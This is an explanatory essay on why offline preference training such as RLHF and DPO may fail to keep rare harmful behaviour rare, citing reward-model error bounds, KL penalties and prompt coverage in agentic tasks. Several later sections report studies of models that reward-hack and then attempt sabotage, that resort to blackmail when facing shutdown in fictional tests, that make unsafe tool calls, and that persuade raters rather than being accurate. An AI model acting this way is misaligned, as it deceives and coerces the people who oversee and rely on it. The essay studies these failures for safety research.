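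Generalisation from similar cases may still help. If annotators have rejected instructions for making many dangerous chemicals, the reward model will probably give a low score to instructions for another one, because the responses share features. This requires preference pairs that contrast complying with refusing, and a network that represents the new case much like the old ones. Generalisation is least likely to help when a harmful response looks like good work, such as correct code with a subtle flaw deliberately added.

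Developers can also deliberately make rare behaviour more common in the data. If adversarial prompts raise its rate from one in a million to one in 100, 120,000 responses would contain about 1,200 examples. But people can only write such prompts for harms they have thought of.

After training, developers can estimate some of the remaining risk by testing the model. For each test prompt, Jones and colleagues measure the probability of a harmful output, which may be above zero even if the model never produces it during the test. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

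### Low error on the data, bad behaviour after training

A behaviour that is rare before preference training may not stay rare. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study how a reward model with low average error on its data can still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning it performs far worse than the best policy. They measure error as the average absolute difference between learned and true rewards, divided by the reward's range.

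If the data distribution gives every response some probability, a low enough error in the reward model provably guarantees low regret. However, for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model to meet that standard and still lead to a bad policy. This can happen whenever a bad policy produces only responses that together make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error. With a permitted error of 0.001, for example, a reward model could wrongly give the top score to responses that make up 0.05% of the data and score everything else correctly. A policy trained on that reward without a penalty could then produce only those responses. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues for the same reason that a reward model should be judged by the policy it leads to, not by its prediction error on reference data.

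Fluri and colleagues show that the problem can persist with regularisation. Under a KL penalty, it arises when the reference policy gives some bad response a small enough probability. The penalty discourages rare responses, but it grows only logarithmically as they get rarer. A response rises from probability $q$ to about 50% if its learned reward exceeds the others by $\beta\log(1/q)$. With $q=10^{-6}$ and $\beta=0.05$, a mistaken advantage of 0.69 is enough, and it adds less than a millionth to the average absolute error.

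Regularisation gives more protection if developers also cap the learned reward. Suppose the reference policy writes a harmful response once in a million times, and that response's learned reward can exceed the others' by at most 1. At $\beta=0.05$, the response could still make up 99.8% of the trained policy's output under a KL penalty alone. With the chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues add, it could occur at most 21 times per million. At $\beta=0.5$, the limits are 7 per million with KL alone and 3 per million with the added penalty, so the choice of penalty matters much less.

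Without a cap, a KL penalty can fail even when the policy stays extremely close to the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed reward errors, where huge overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose errors give one in a trillion of the reference policy's responses a learned reward of at least a million. A policy that produces such a response once in 100,000 times gains at least 10 in average learned reward, though its true quality hardly changes and its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0002.

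If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty instead raises true quality without limit, provided that true quality has no upper bound. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and a direct search for high-scoring text found only modest rewards on extremely improbable text. This particular failure may therefore be uncommon. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and their samples of 16,000 and 30,000 texts are too small to reveal much about one-in-a-million responses.

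Offline training can also remove good behaviour. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a problem with three responses in which the starting model is already the best available policy, but the data rarely include the best response. If that response loses a comparison by chance, training makes the model less likely to give it. With rewards between 0 and 1, DPO has at least about a 10% chance of ending more than 0.1 worse than the starting model, and so does $\chi$PO with a penalty weight of 1 or less. $\chi$PO's guarantee that the result will be close to the starting model or better doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy. A developer who trains on other models' responses therefore can't rely on it.

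### Prompts outside the training data

The guarantees also assume that people will use the model on prompts like those in the dataset. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate this mismatch from the mismatch in responses. Their coefficient is the square root of the average ratio, and it satisfies

$$C\;\le\;C_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{pol}},\qquad C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\right]}$$

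where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts in use, $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is the distribution of labelled prompts, and $C_{\text{pol}}$ is the response mismatch on the worst prompt. Suppose agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to act for a user, make up 30% of use but only 0.3% of the labelled prompts. If the prompts otherwise match, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is about 5.5, so the bound on the reward error is 5.5 times as large. If the dataset contains no agentic tasks at all, the bound is infinite.

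*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, published by Anthropic in November 2025) shows what can happen when safety training covers too narrow a range of prompts. The researchers trained a model in coding environments where it could cheat. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. They then gave it RLHF safety training on ordinary chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, while more varied safety training worked better. This training wasn't purely offline, because the model generated new responses as it learned, so the result illustrates prompt coverage but doesn't test offline methods.

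Anthropic reported a similar gap in its released models. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they acted as agents facing shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tool use. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat-based training, the model improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests, even though the tools were no help with the requests.

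Other experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show that training can reduce misaligned behaviour even when its prompts don't resemble those in use. Supervised training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user about an ethical dilemma reduced it to about 1%, although these conversations involved no tools. The researchers think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour. This fits the idea that shared features can make up for missing prompts, but the experiments didn't measure features or use offline preference training.

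The gap between chat and tool use also appears in open models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five of them on 384 harmful requests each, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Safety reminders in the instructions reduced this rate in every model but didn't eliminate it. Missing agentic prompts in the training data are a plausible but unconfirmed cause, because the study didn't examine that data and the wording differed between the two versions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

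### Long tasks and unfamiliar outputs

Coverage is harder to achieve in long agentic tasks because the coefficient for a sequence of actions can grow exponentially with its length. Tool use makes this worse because the result of each action determines what the model sees next. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a kind of situation missing from the data, about 40% of ten-step tasks and more than 99% of 100-step tasks will include at least one. Raters who compare only finished tasks also provide little information about which step caused a failure.

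*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a penalty for tasks with many steps. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies choose in a given situation, whereas this one compares how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. A chi-squared version provably improves the unknown true reward under the paper's assumptions, and it prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in simulated environments. The penalty works by keeping the agent near familiar situations, so it provides no evidence about unfamiliar ones.

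More capable models cause a related problem because they can write things that no model in the dataset could have written, such as a long, original proof. The reward model then has to extrapolate from weaker work. Asking people to judge the new outputs would help only if those people could tell whether the work is correct.

### Faults that better coverage would not fix

Even with excellent coverage, a reward model learns any mistakes its annotators share. If raters are easy to manipulate, a model can also win comparisons by becoming more persuasive instead of more accurate.

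A developer can distinguish these faults from poor coverage by asking both the original annotators and independent experts to judge the trained model's responses. If the annotators disagree with the reward model's scores, poor coverage is a likely cause. If they agree with the scores but the experts don't, the annotators are probably mistaken. Without this check, the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, Kutasov and colleagues found that filtering agentic examples with their RLHF preference model worked poorly, and they suspect the model was badly calibrated for those situations. Either missing data or bad judgements could have caused the poor calibration.

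*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that harmful actions differ from harmful text in a way that training can't fix. An action may be harmful because it exceeds the authority the user granted, and the model's input doesn't show that authority. Deleting a record may be acceptable for one user and forbidden for another, even when the model's input is identical. No set of comparisons could then teach the model the difference, so the paper recommends enforcing permissions outside the model. The argument is weaker if developers can state the permissions in the prompt, because a model can learn to follow them, but that would require training data in which permissions vary.

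### The case for offline training

Despite these limits, developers can still use offline training for much of the work. They can reuse existing comparisons instead of collecting fresh feedback, which Huang and colleagues describe as costly and impractical in many settings. Because the data stay fixed, developers can repeat a run or compare two methods on the same comparisons, and an outside auditor can inspect all the data before training starts. In an online loop, the auditor would have to examine each new round. Offline training is also simpler to run than PPO, but its stability depends on the settings, as DPO's collapse at low $\beta$ showed.

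*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides evidence that offline training can also work for agents. Plaut tested models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tool-use tasks. All 19 open-weight models scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. DPO on pairs of recorded agent runs then made four of these models much safer on held-out tasks, and 84% of the gain remained after further DPO for helpfulness. One collection of 3,888 recorded runs was enough to test 480 combinations of models and training settings.

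The held-out tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, and AI models did all the judging. The result therefore supports offline training when the dataset contains the right kind of prompts. Safer models were also less helpful, even though some recorded runs were both safe and helpful. No training configuration taught a model to combine the two, so having good examples in the data wasn't enough.

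Developers can also make better use of the labels they have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to write. The method improved results on summarisation and chat without new labels. But it needs the original policy's probabilities, and it can't give weight to responses missing from the data.

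Offline training is easiest to justify as one stage among several. It can shape common behaviour before developers collect fresh comparisons, test the model adversarially and restrict what it can do as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues found that gains from earlier supervised training survived later reinforcement learning and added to its benefits. But developers still need evidence of safety from the later stages. If a harmful behaviour never appeared in the comparisons, they can't conclude from the preference data alone that it will stay rare.
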